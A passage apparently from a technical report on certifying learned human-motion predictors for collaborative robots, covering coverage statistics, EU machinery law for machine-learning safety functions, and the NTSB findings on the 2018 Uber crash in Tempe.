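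Little of this gain seems to come from forecasting where people will go. When the researchers gave the final network true poses, its predictions for 0.4 seconds ahead were off by 6.7 cm on average, compared with 8.8 cm for a forecast that nobody moves. The average joint therefore moves less than 10 cm in that time, while the fixed limit allows for 64 cm, although about 2% of positions still fall outside that limit. Much of the reduction in volume probably comes from recognising when the person is moving slowly, which is easier than predicting where a fast reach will end.

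The predictor left out 1.75% of positions, more than the 1% its calibration allowed. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the test data contain faster movements than the calibration data. That is plausible, and unsurprising with only one person in each dataset. If the two actors are exchangeable, the test actor has an even chance of being the harder one to predict, and recording millions of frames of the calibration actor would not change that. By the rule for calibration sets, at least 19 workers must be recorded to have a 95% chance that the next worker is no harder to predict than the worst one recorded. With only one person tested, the difference between 98.25% and 97.93% coverage is very weak evidence of which model would cover more of a factory's staff.

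### Whether the comparison is fair to the standard

The standard has a higher speed for hands, which ISO had already set at 2.0 m/s for distances up to half a metre in the 2010 edition of ISO 13855. The shield's developers cite this edition throughout. Thumm and Althoff took 2.0 m/s from it for the first version of the shield, and the later papers use its 1.6 m/s.

The choice affects seven of the ten 0.04-second steps that the predictor looks ahead. In the first six, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers less than half a metre, so the higher speed applies. At the seventh, the half-metre minimum for the walking speed applies. The standard's rule would give the regions that the researchers tested only at the last three steps. At the other seven, its regions would have been larger, so the standard might have covered more than 97.93% of positions. If the regions are plain spheres, their average volume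 over all ten steps would have grown by only about 18%, so the learned regions would still be far smaller.

The standard's formula also adds a reach-in distance, which the comparison does not mention. ISO's walking speed also does not describe every joint. When someone walks at 1.2 m/s, each foot is still on the floor for more than half the time, so it has to swing forward at more than 2.4 m/s. Some of the positions outside the fixed limit may therefore be the feet of people strolling across a studio, and would not show that their bodies moved faster than 1.6 m/s.

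The result still counts against SARA shield with the fixed limit, because the shield applies 1.6 m/s to every body part. Its proof assumes that no part ever approaches faster than that, and Thumm and colleagues state that this assumption did not hold in their experiments. The learned version has the same problem, since its spheres grow at the same speed between steps.

### The trial with a real arm

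The researchers also connected the learned system to a real robot arm and report that the arm always came to a complete stop before the operator could reach it. They do not give the number of operators, approaches or hours, so the trial cannot support an estimate of how often the system fails. If an arm stops in time in all of n independent approaches, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, so even 300 successful approaches would only show that the rate is below about 1%.

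The trial also used different equipment, a camera that measures depth directly, whereas the method for the recordings combined two views. The new camera's errors could be larger or smaller, and the multipliers from Human3.6M would not reflect the difference unless somebody recalibrated them. A motion-capture system in the same room could have shown whether the operator stayed inside the predicted spheres, but the paper does not report the coverage for this trial.

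### Nine hundred misses an hour

Even if the predictor had met its target of a 1% miss rate, it would have missed 900 times an hour, because it makes 25 predictions a second, or 90,000 an hour. Standards for machine controls grade each safety function by its performance level, from a to e. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, explains these levels in terms of the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, the second strictest, permits less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, 900 an hour would be 900 million times that limit. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), the previous robot standard often required level d regardless of the robot or application, while the 2025 edition sets the level for each function by its risk.

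The fixed limit also fails this test. On Human3.6M it missed 2.07% of positions, which would be 1,863 misses an hour. Yet inspectors accept safety distances calculated from the same speed, so the comparison cannot be right as it stands.

The performance level measures faults in equipment. iTeh's *ISO/DTR 13849-3*, a summary of a draft technical report on the calculation, lists the main inputs: the average time before a component fails dangerously, the share of faults that self-tests catch, and the chance that one cause disables two channels at once. ISO published the final report in 2026. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* explains that engineers add the dangerous failure rates of all the components in the chain. Rockwell Automation gives one of its laser scanners a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which leaves 9.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the level d allowance for the controller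 and the brakes. None of these rates depends on what the worker does. If somebody runs into the cell at 3 m/s, the arm may hit them even though every component works, and the calculated failure rate will not change.

A fault in equipment also lasts longer than a wrong prediction. A scanner that stops detecting people leaves everybody unprotected until a self-test or a technician finds the fault, while a wrong prediction is replaced by a new one 40 milliseconds later.

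Sensor standards come closer to what a predictor needs. IEC 61496-3, the 2025 standard for safety laser scanners, has requirements for the minimum probability of detecting an object. According to the contents list in iTeh's *Varnost strojev*, the 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1, which covers sensors that protect people, has a table of minimum coverage probabilities and another of assumed demand rates (how often somebody needs the protection). But sensors measure where a person is now, and a predictor given a perfect measurement can still be wrong about where the person will be in 0.4 seconds.

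### From misses to encounters

The 900 misses are also hard to interpret because the coverage counts each sphere separately, and each prediction contains 130 spheres, one for each of 13 joints at ten steps. At the measured miss rate of 1.75%, the misses could all fall in the same few predictions, leaving 98.25% of predictions completely right, or they could be spread out so that every prediction has at least one. The induction depends on whole predictions being right, and the published coverage does not show how many are.

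Most misses are harmless. An ankle can leave its sphere while the arm is a metre above it. A hand can leave its sphere on the side away from the robot, or by one centimetre in a place where the arm never goes. The arm may already be braking for another reason, or the next prediction may correct the error in time. Misses also come in runs. If each fast reach causes ten misses in a row, 900 misses an hour come from only 90 reaches.

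Misses do not occur at random, though, if Thumm and colleagues are right that fast movements caused many of them in their test. A sudden reach towards the arm is then both harder to predict than ordinary movement and more likely to end in a collision. The share of misses that are harmless could be very high across a whole recording but much lower in the encounters that matter for safety. Thumm and colleagues list reasoning about critical safety situations as future work.

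A certifier needs a figure per encounter. An encounter could be each time a worker comes close enough for the arm to need its prediction, and it would count as a failure if the worker entered the arm's path, outside the predicted region, before the arm had stopped. The rate of dangerous contacts is then a product:

dangerous contacts per hour = encounters per hour × chance of a miss in an encounter × chance that a miss leads to a dangerous contact

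Suppose a worker reaches towards the arm 60 times an hour, and the certifier borrows the level d figure of one dangerous failure in a million hours as a target. If every miss led to a dangerous contact, the predictor could miss only once in 60 million encounters. Conformal calibration would need about 60 million recorded encounters to guarantee this, or a million hours of work at that bench. If only one miss in a thousand led to a dangerous contact, one miss in 60,000 encounters would be acceptable, and a thousand hours of recordings might be enough. A factory could collect that from one workstation in half a year.

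The evidence then also has to support the factor of a thousand, and for the reason above, that support cannot come from the whole recording. One way to provide it is to keep the contact-energy limits from 2024 as a second layer, so that the arm is already moving gently whenever it is near a person and a miss leads to only a light touch. This layer would need its own reachable set for the worker, computed without the predictor. If both layers relied on the same wrong prediction, the arm would move fast where the worker's hand turned out to be.

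### Actors with no robot in the room

The actors recorded in Human3.6M were not working beside a robot, so they had no reason to snatch a hand away from a moving arm, lean round it to see a part, or reach past it because they had learned that it always stops. Their movements may be faster or slower than those of real workers. If people move cautiously near a machine, a predictor calibrated on the actors would produce larger regions than necessary. But workers may also jump when the arm starts unexpectedly, and the recordings would contain few movements like that.

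Thumm and colleagues provide some evidence from the fixed version of the shield. They recorded six participants beside a stopped robot, then ran the same tasks with the robot moving. With SARA shield, the robot covered 93.7% of the distance it would have covered with no safety layer in the live trial, and about 92.5% in the simulations. With the version that stops before any contact, it covered 55.9% in the live trial and 59.2% in the simulations. They conclude that performance does not differ significantly when the user is aware of the robot.

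This is reassuring about the arm's output, which depends on how close people usually are, but it is much weaker evidence about how well the model predicts movement. A worker who made one startled movement an hour, far faster than anything in the recordings, would barely change the average output and could still be outside the predicted region each time. The paper does not compare participants' speeds or movements between the two conditions.

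Researchers could settle the question by running the predictor beside a moving arm, using motion capture to record where people went, and reporting the share of encounters in which anyone left the predicted region. In the first stage, the shield could obey the fixed limit while the predictor ran without controlling anything. That would be safer for the participants, and it would show whether a robot in the room changes how people move.

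It would not be enough on its own, because handing control to the predictor could cause a policy-induced shift. The arm could then pass closer to the worker's hands at higher speed, and workers may flinch more at first and grow careless after a month. Calibration data for the installed system must come from encounters recorded while the predictor controls the arm, with the same staff and for long enough for their habits to settle.

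## What European machinery law asks of learned safety functions

A company that wants to sell the learned version of SARA shield in the European Union will soon have to comply with a new law. *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), numbered 2023/1230 and known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. Most of it applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). It has special rules for machine learning that performs a safety function, meaning a protective measure whose failure could increase the risk. SARA shield's predictor is part of such a function because the arm stops or keeps moving depending on the predictor's output.

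### Who has to assess the predictor

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. They analyse the risks, show that the machine meets the essential health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such a system built in.

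The outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved for this work. *Regulierte Intelligenz* (Gorenflos López, 2025), a presentation for the German machinery association VDMA, lists the three routes. The notified body can examine the design, leaving the manufacturer to check that production matches it. It can also assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or it can examine an individual machine. The choice matters for a predictor that needs calibration in each factory. Examining the design once could cover the network but not the size of the predicted regions, which would differ from plant to plant. Examining each installation would cover both but cost much more.

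According to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), the notified body assesses only the learned system when it is part of a larger machine. This is awkward for a predictor, because whether a miss is dangerous also depends on the arm and the bench. The assessment therefore needs to cover at least the software that compares the two reachable sets.

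The European Parliament and Council also limit what a manufacturer may assume about people. Annex III requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors do not lead to hazardous situations. The preamble adds that a machine fails to comply only under conditions that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A worker's lunge for a dropped screw seems readily predictable, even though nobody can predict when it will happen, so a manufacturer could not easily excuse a predictor that misses lunges by calling them abnormal. However, these provisions do not specify a permitted miss rate.

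### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

SARA shield's networks learn from recordings before use, and their weights then stay fixed. Whether such a network needs an outside assessment depends on what "self-evolving behaviour" means, and the testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define it.

On the narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning in use is self-evolving. The wording supports this, because "self-evolving behaviour" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches" if every trained network counted. The preamble also exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can't learn. Annex III requires manufacturers to assess hazards that may arise during the machine's life as its behaviour evolves, which makes most sense for a machine that changes after the sale.

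The broad reading, which Intertek supports, includes networks that learned only before the sale. The exemption in the preamble has a second condition, that the software is programmed only to execute certain automated functions, and nobody programmed the rules inside a trained network in the usual sense. The European Parliament and Council also cited data dependency and opacity among their reasons for requiring outside assessment, and both apply to a network that no longer learns.

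The best argument for the broad reading is that the rule would cover few systems under the narrow one. Annex III already prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation, and a manufacturer would struggle to make a safety function that keeps learning comply with that prohibition. Intertek also notes that the vast majority of AI systems in use do their learning before they are deployed.

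Although the narrow reading is closer to the wording, the broad one better reflects the danger. Freezing a network makes it easier to test because the assessor examines the same network that the customer will use. But a frozen predictor is still exposed to distribution shift and cannot adapt to it.

Official guidance has not settled the question. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, but in April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission released four chapters in November, none of them about AI. As of October, the drafting group had not fully approved its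 text on AI safety functions.

The guide will not be legally binding, as the Commission confirmed in the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). In a discussion of seat belts at the same meeting, member states warned that courts would follow the legal text. Until a court rules, a manufacturer with a frozen predictor risks either spending time and money on an unnecessary assessment or skipping a required one and putting an illegal machine on the market.

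### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Machinery with AI was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly alongside the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers objected to meeting two sets of rules for one machine. In plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, VDMA's deputy executive director Hartmut Rauen called this "burdensome double regulation" and warned that the AI Act was delaying the use of AI in industry.

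The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a part of the AI Act's list where only a few of the Act's articles apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Machinery Regulation is now the main technical framework for AI safety functions in machines.

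The Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III, reflecting the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, accuracy, logs and monitoring after sale. These must apply by 2 August 2028, but the separate outside assessment still starts in January 2027. Notified bodies may therefore have to judge predictors for about a year and a half before machinery law has specific requirements for the data behind them.

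The meaning of "self-evolving" also affects which systems these future rules will cover. The rules will apply to AI systems that count as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Gorenflos López explains that a system meets that definition only if it is a safety component or is itself the product, and the product needs a third-party assessment. On the narrow reading, a frozen predictor would not have to meet the new requirements on data and monitoring either, unless its machine needs a third-party assessment for another reason.

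VDMA wanted machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct rules but objected to how legislators were doing it. During the negotiations it complained of "complicated new provisions" and said it preferred the original rules to a halfway solution. Its complaint about duplication is reasonable, since overlapping paperwork does not make a robot arm safer. But that complaint does not justify dropping outside assessment, which the omnibus kept while removing most of the overlap.

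According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four manufacturers' associations had earlier asked to postpone the machine-learning categories, and with them outside assessment, until at least 24 months after the official interpretation was complete. They argued that companies could not choose a safety design while the meaning of the rule was unclear. In November 2025 the European Trade Union Confederation objected that postponing the assessments would increase uncertainty and put more non-compliant machines into use, and that machines with AI safety functions are classed as high-risk for good reason. The associations dropped the request from their next position paper without explanation.

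The omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as optimising performance. A manufacturer could therefore use the predictor to plan routes that keep the arm out of the worker's way, and leave stopping to a separate shield with the fixed speed limit. A wrong prediction would reduce output, but the shield would still stop the arm. The manufacturer would give up the smaller safety regions, but would have a good case that the predictor has no safety function. That case would fail if the predictor could override the shield, because the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people.

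### Standards for AI in safety functions

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following harmonised standards. If the Official Journal lists a standard for a requirement, a machine built to that standard is presumed to meet the requirement. At the April 2026 meeting, the European Commission reported that a review of about 670 older machinery standards was nearly complete, and participants worried that these standards only partly covered the new requirements on AI. Under the omnibus, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Self-evolving safety functions still need a notified body, even if the manufacturer follows a standard.

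The most relevant technical document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, which IBF Solutions describes as the first to establish a basis for AI in functional safety. It classifies an AI system by its use and by how far existing safety methods apply to its technology. The most demanding use is inside a safety function where the system makes decisions automatically, as the predictor does when its output allows the arm to move. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I technology. They are not enough for Class II, but developers can name the properties the system needs and find other methods to achieve them. Class III covers technology for which developers cannot do this.

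A motion predictor probably belongs in Class II. Its developers can specify the property they need, that the worker stays inside the region, and coverage tests measure part of it. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but no requirements that a notified body could certify against. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to succeed it and supply requirements. IBF Solutions notes that the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, deals with unintended self-developing behaviour in AI. That is a different problem from a frozen network that works as designed but misjudges a person.

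### What an assessor could examine

A notified body could organise its work around AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), the method Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York. AMLAS covers each stage from the safety requirements of the whole machine to the network's use in service. At each stage, the developers write an argument in Goal Structuring Notation and attach their evidence. The Machinery Regulation does not mention AMLAS, but an assessor can check the files it produces.

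The developers start with a requirement on the machine, such as that the arm must be still before a hand reaches it, and turn it into requirements on the network. These could be that the worker leaves the predicted region in no more than one encounter in 60,000, as in the earlier example, and that this still holds when the worker wears gloves or carries a box that hides one arm. An assessor can measure the stopping time and check the arithmetic, but no accepted figure exists for how often a prediction about a person may be wrong, so the manufacturer has to propose one and defend it.

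AMLAS requires developers to show that their recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The established test of accuracy is to check the recorded positions against a motion-capture system. The recordings used for SARA shield's predictor would do badly on relevance, since the actors had no robot beside them. Completeness is harder to judge because there is no agreed list of the ways people move near a robot. An assessor can count the trainees, the left-handed workers and the times somebody cleared a jam, but can identify a missing movement only by thinking of it.

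Training is the easiest stage to check, because it concerns the software more than the people. The developers record which networks and settings they tried, and an assessor can repeat the training. The assessor should also confirm that the developers split the data by person, as Thumm and colleagues did. If frames of the same worker appear in both the training and the test data, the network is tested on habits it has already learned.

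Verification requires testing the network on data that its developers have not seen. If the encounters are independent, 180,000 of them without a miss would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 60,000. At 60 encounters an hour, this would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half at one workstation. Developers who retrain the network after a failure need fresh data, because they now know what was in the test.

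Measuring coverage this way is well understood, but there is no accepted test for deciding which encounters to include. A year and a half of ordinary work might contain very few lunges. Asking volunteers to lunge would provide more, but they may move differently because they know what is coming. AMLAS also allows mathematical proofs about the network. A proof could show that a slight change in the camera image moves the predicted region only slightly, but not that the worker will be inside it.

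At deployment, the assessor can test the network with the cameras and arm it will use. The assessor can cover a camera to check whether the arm falls back to a stop, and time how long that takes. The system can also check its own predictions, logging almost every miss, because the cameras capture where the worker is 0.4 seconds after each forecast. For self-evolving systems, the European Parliament and Council require that the machine can record data on its safety decisions and that these data are kept for a year. However, the requirement exists only to let manufacturers prove conformity if an authority asks, and it does not oblige anyone to look for a rise in misses.

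Deployment lacks an accepted test of whether people have changed their behaviour because of the robot. An assessor would need to know how long a trial must run before habits settle, and how large a rise in misses should take the predictor out of service. The plant might then recalibrate the predictor. If the manufacturer planned for such updates, the original risk assessment has to cover them. An unplanned change counts as a substantial modification only if it adds to the danger and also requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes responsible as a manufacturer. Shrinking the predicted regions could make the arm more dangerous without requiring those measures, in which case it would not count as a substantial modification.

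Researchers on CSI:Cobot, a project at the universities of Sheffield and York, tried some of these methods on a manufacturing cell where a worker and a collaborative robot share a spot welder. They listed the hazards and used software to generate a safety controller that slows or stops the robot when a sensor detects one. They then checked the controller with a program that explores every state of a mathematical model of the cell, and ran the controller in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell.

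This is good evidence that a controller responds correctly once the sensors have detected a hazard, and it would help an assessor at the deployment stage. It does not test a forecast of the worker's movements, because the controller reacts to where the sensors detect the worker, and the simulated worker makes only the movements its programmers gave it.

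## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and its two mistaken models of people

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. A modified Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee, the operator, behind the wheel.

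The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had relied on two models of people, and both were wrong during the same six seconds. One was software that predicted where other road users would go. The other was an assumption that the operator would watch the road and take over whenever the car made a mistake.

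### From first detection to impact

The system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to drive along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary.

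Whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if it had just appeared. The car's data show how often this happened with Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
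| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the system's predictions put the pedestrian in the car's path. At that point, the system planned to steer around her as if she were standing still. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time.

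The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, because it discarded their tracking history each time their classification changed.

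To compute a reachable set, which covers everywhere a person could get to in a given time, the car would not have had to classify Herzberg. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the 4.1-metre-wide lane to its left. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that machine-safety standards assume, she could have covered 6.2 metres before the car arrived, enough to reach its lane. But a car that braked for everyone who could reach its lane would also brake for people waiting at the kerb.

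### One second without braking

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the system delay braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. They defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

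During the delay, the system relied on the operator to notice the danger without a warning and act within about a second. The delay also used up most of the remaining time to brake. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Because brakes take a fraction of a second to respond, full braking at that moment would probably have led to a near miss or a much slower impact.

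Removing the delay alone would have helped much less. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to build up from nothing to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

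### A missing category of behaviour

Uber had reason to expect people to cross this road outside a crosswalk. The median had brick paths that looked like walkways, along with four signs against crossing. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even used motorised dummies to train its operators to handle such pedestrians, but its predictor assigned them no goal.

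Average prediction error, a common way to score a predictor, would not have revealed the omission. Suppose a predictor is off by 0.5 metres for most road users and by 5 metres for people crossing away from crosswalks, who make up one in a thousand of the recordings. Its average error is 0.5045 metres, so the larger errors for these people raise the average by less than half a centimetre. Coverage can hide such errors too, because it is also an average.

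Tests on recordings can also miss the discarded tracking history. In recordings with hand-checked labels, each person keeps the same label throughout, so the predictor never has to handle a changing classification. Finding that fault requires running the whole system, from sensors to brakes.

Developers can look for missing categories by listing what people do on the intended roads and testing each behaviour separately. Uber's operators could have identified the behaviour missing from its system. A safety case should also state what the car does with an object it cannot classify. Uber's system treated such objects as stationary, which was the least cautious assumption for someone walking towards the car's lane.

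### The operator as a fallback

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

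The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The streetlights were adequate, and nothing blocked the view. To stop in time, the operator would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The fallback could probably have worked, but only if the operator had been watching the road.

Uber could check whether its operators were watching the road, because every car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could calculate what share of operators used their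 phones. Still, catching 18 operators with infrequent checks was a reason to doubt the assumption that operators watched the road.

In autumn 2017 Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which let it run more cars. That person's main task had been to record unusual events, and a new tablet made this easier for the driver to do alone. But the second employee had also kept watch and, as the NTSB notes, their presence had reminded the driver of the driver's responsibilities.

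### Automation complacency

The NTSB attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. Drawing on research in aviation and other fields, it concluded that better automation makes operators more likely to miss its failures. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Each uneventful trip seemed to show that the car was safe, but it may also have made the operator, who was the fallback, less attentive. This is a form of policy-induced shift in which the supervisor's behavior changes.

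A recent experiment shows how supervision can fail even with modern monitoring. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 45 people each took five 25-minute drives in a simulator over about two weeks. The car steered and controlled its speed, but the driver had to supervise it. Cameras tracked the driver's gaze, and a warning sounded if they looked away for 5 seconds straight or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. Near the end of the last drive, the car did not respond to a speed-limit sign and kept going towards a construction barrier, while the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

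| | No earlier limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

The first group's car had handled everything until the unannounced failure. The second group's car had asked the driver to take over five times in every drive, and these drivers reacted significantly sooner to the failure. Drivers may therefore be slower to take over from a system that rarely needs their help.

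This is good evidence that some drivers miss an obvious failure despite gaze monitoring, but weaker evidence that their supervision got worse with practice. The failure happened only in the fifth drive, so there is no comparison with new drivers. Drivers looked away from the road around 20% of the time throughout. Most participants were young men, and the researchers had asked them to make the journey comfortable, which differs from a paid operator's instructions.

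Other studies give more direct evidence of decline. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on real roads in which the odds of distraction while the automation was on rose from week to week. Attention can also fall within a single drive. Rice Magazine reports that in a study by Eric Greenlee, Pat DeLucia and their colleagues, people monitoring an automated car detected at best about 88% of hazards, even in the first ten minutes. Greenlee told Rice University (2019) that the problem "gets worse as time passes".

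Instructions may help. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a meta-study in which drivers who were motivated or told to watch the traffic understood it better under automation than when driving manually, so complacency is not inevitable. But Uber's operators also had instructions to watch the road, and Nkusi and colleagues reminded their participants before every drive.

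### Evidence that a human fallback needs

A safety case that counts on an operator contains a second probability:

crashes per hour = hazards per hour that the system mishandles × chance that the operator also fails to act in time

Suppose the system mishandles one hazard in 10,000 hours. If operators miss 1% of these, there is one crash in a million hours. If they miss 34%, the share of time this operator spent looking down, there is one in about 29,000 hours. The operators' miss rate also depends on how often the system fails, because people may watch a reliable system less closely. A developer therefore cannot measure operators' performance in an early, unreliable version of the car and assume they will perform as well when the car improves.

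*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) argues that safety cases for road testing must consider how effective human supervisors are in practice, given the kinds of failure they will face. A training certificate is weak evidence that a supervisor will be effective. Uber's operator had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash.

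Better evidence would come from staging failures without warning on a closed course, after operators had spent weeks with a car that usually worked. As with the robot arm, even 300 successes in 300 trials would only support a miss rate below about 1%. The failures would need to resemble those expected on the road, including ones where the car gives no alarm. Frequent staged failures might also keep operators alert, as the announced limits seem to have done in the simulator, and the result would then apply only while the staging continued.

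### The operator or the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

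Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking. He agrees with the NTSB's emphasis on lost vigilance, which he considers inevitable after so many routine laps, but finds it inexplicable that the board named the operator as the probable cause. He also rejects "automation complacency" as an explanation because it locates the fault in the person's mind. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt gave the company much of the responsibility. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* quotes him calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority.

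An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which supports the board's finding. But according to simulations, so would Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, so this alone is not a reason to single out the operator. Green's argument also has a weakness, because the operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a television show, as well as losing vigilance. Because the inspection records are missing, we can't tell how unusual this operator was.

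The organisational explanation is more useful to a certifier. The operator could have prevented this crash by watching the road, but only the company could have found out whether its operators generally did so. The company also chose how many people to put in each car and which automatic protections to leave on, and replacing one operator would not have changed any of this.

### What Uber changed and what the board recommended

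Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new predictor could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed. Uber removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. It also worked with Volvo to keep the factory emergency braking on.

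In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is evidence that the engineers fixed the known faults, but it can't show whether other behaviours were still missing. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but only for speeds up to 25 mph.

Uber put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problems with oversight. The 2026 simulator results suggest that gaze warnings alone would not be enough.

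The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to make developers' voluntary safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them, including the plans for monitoring operators. It also asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application. When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona still let companies test with an operator on board under the same rules as ordinary vehicles.

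## Testing pedestrian predictors on recorded crowds

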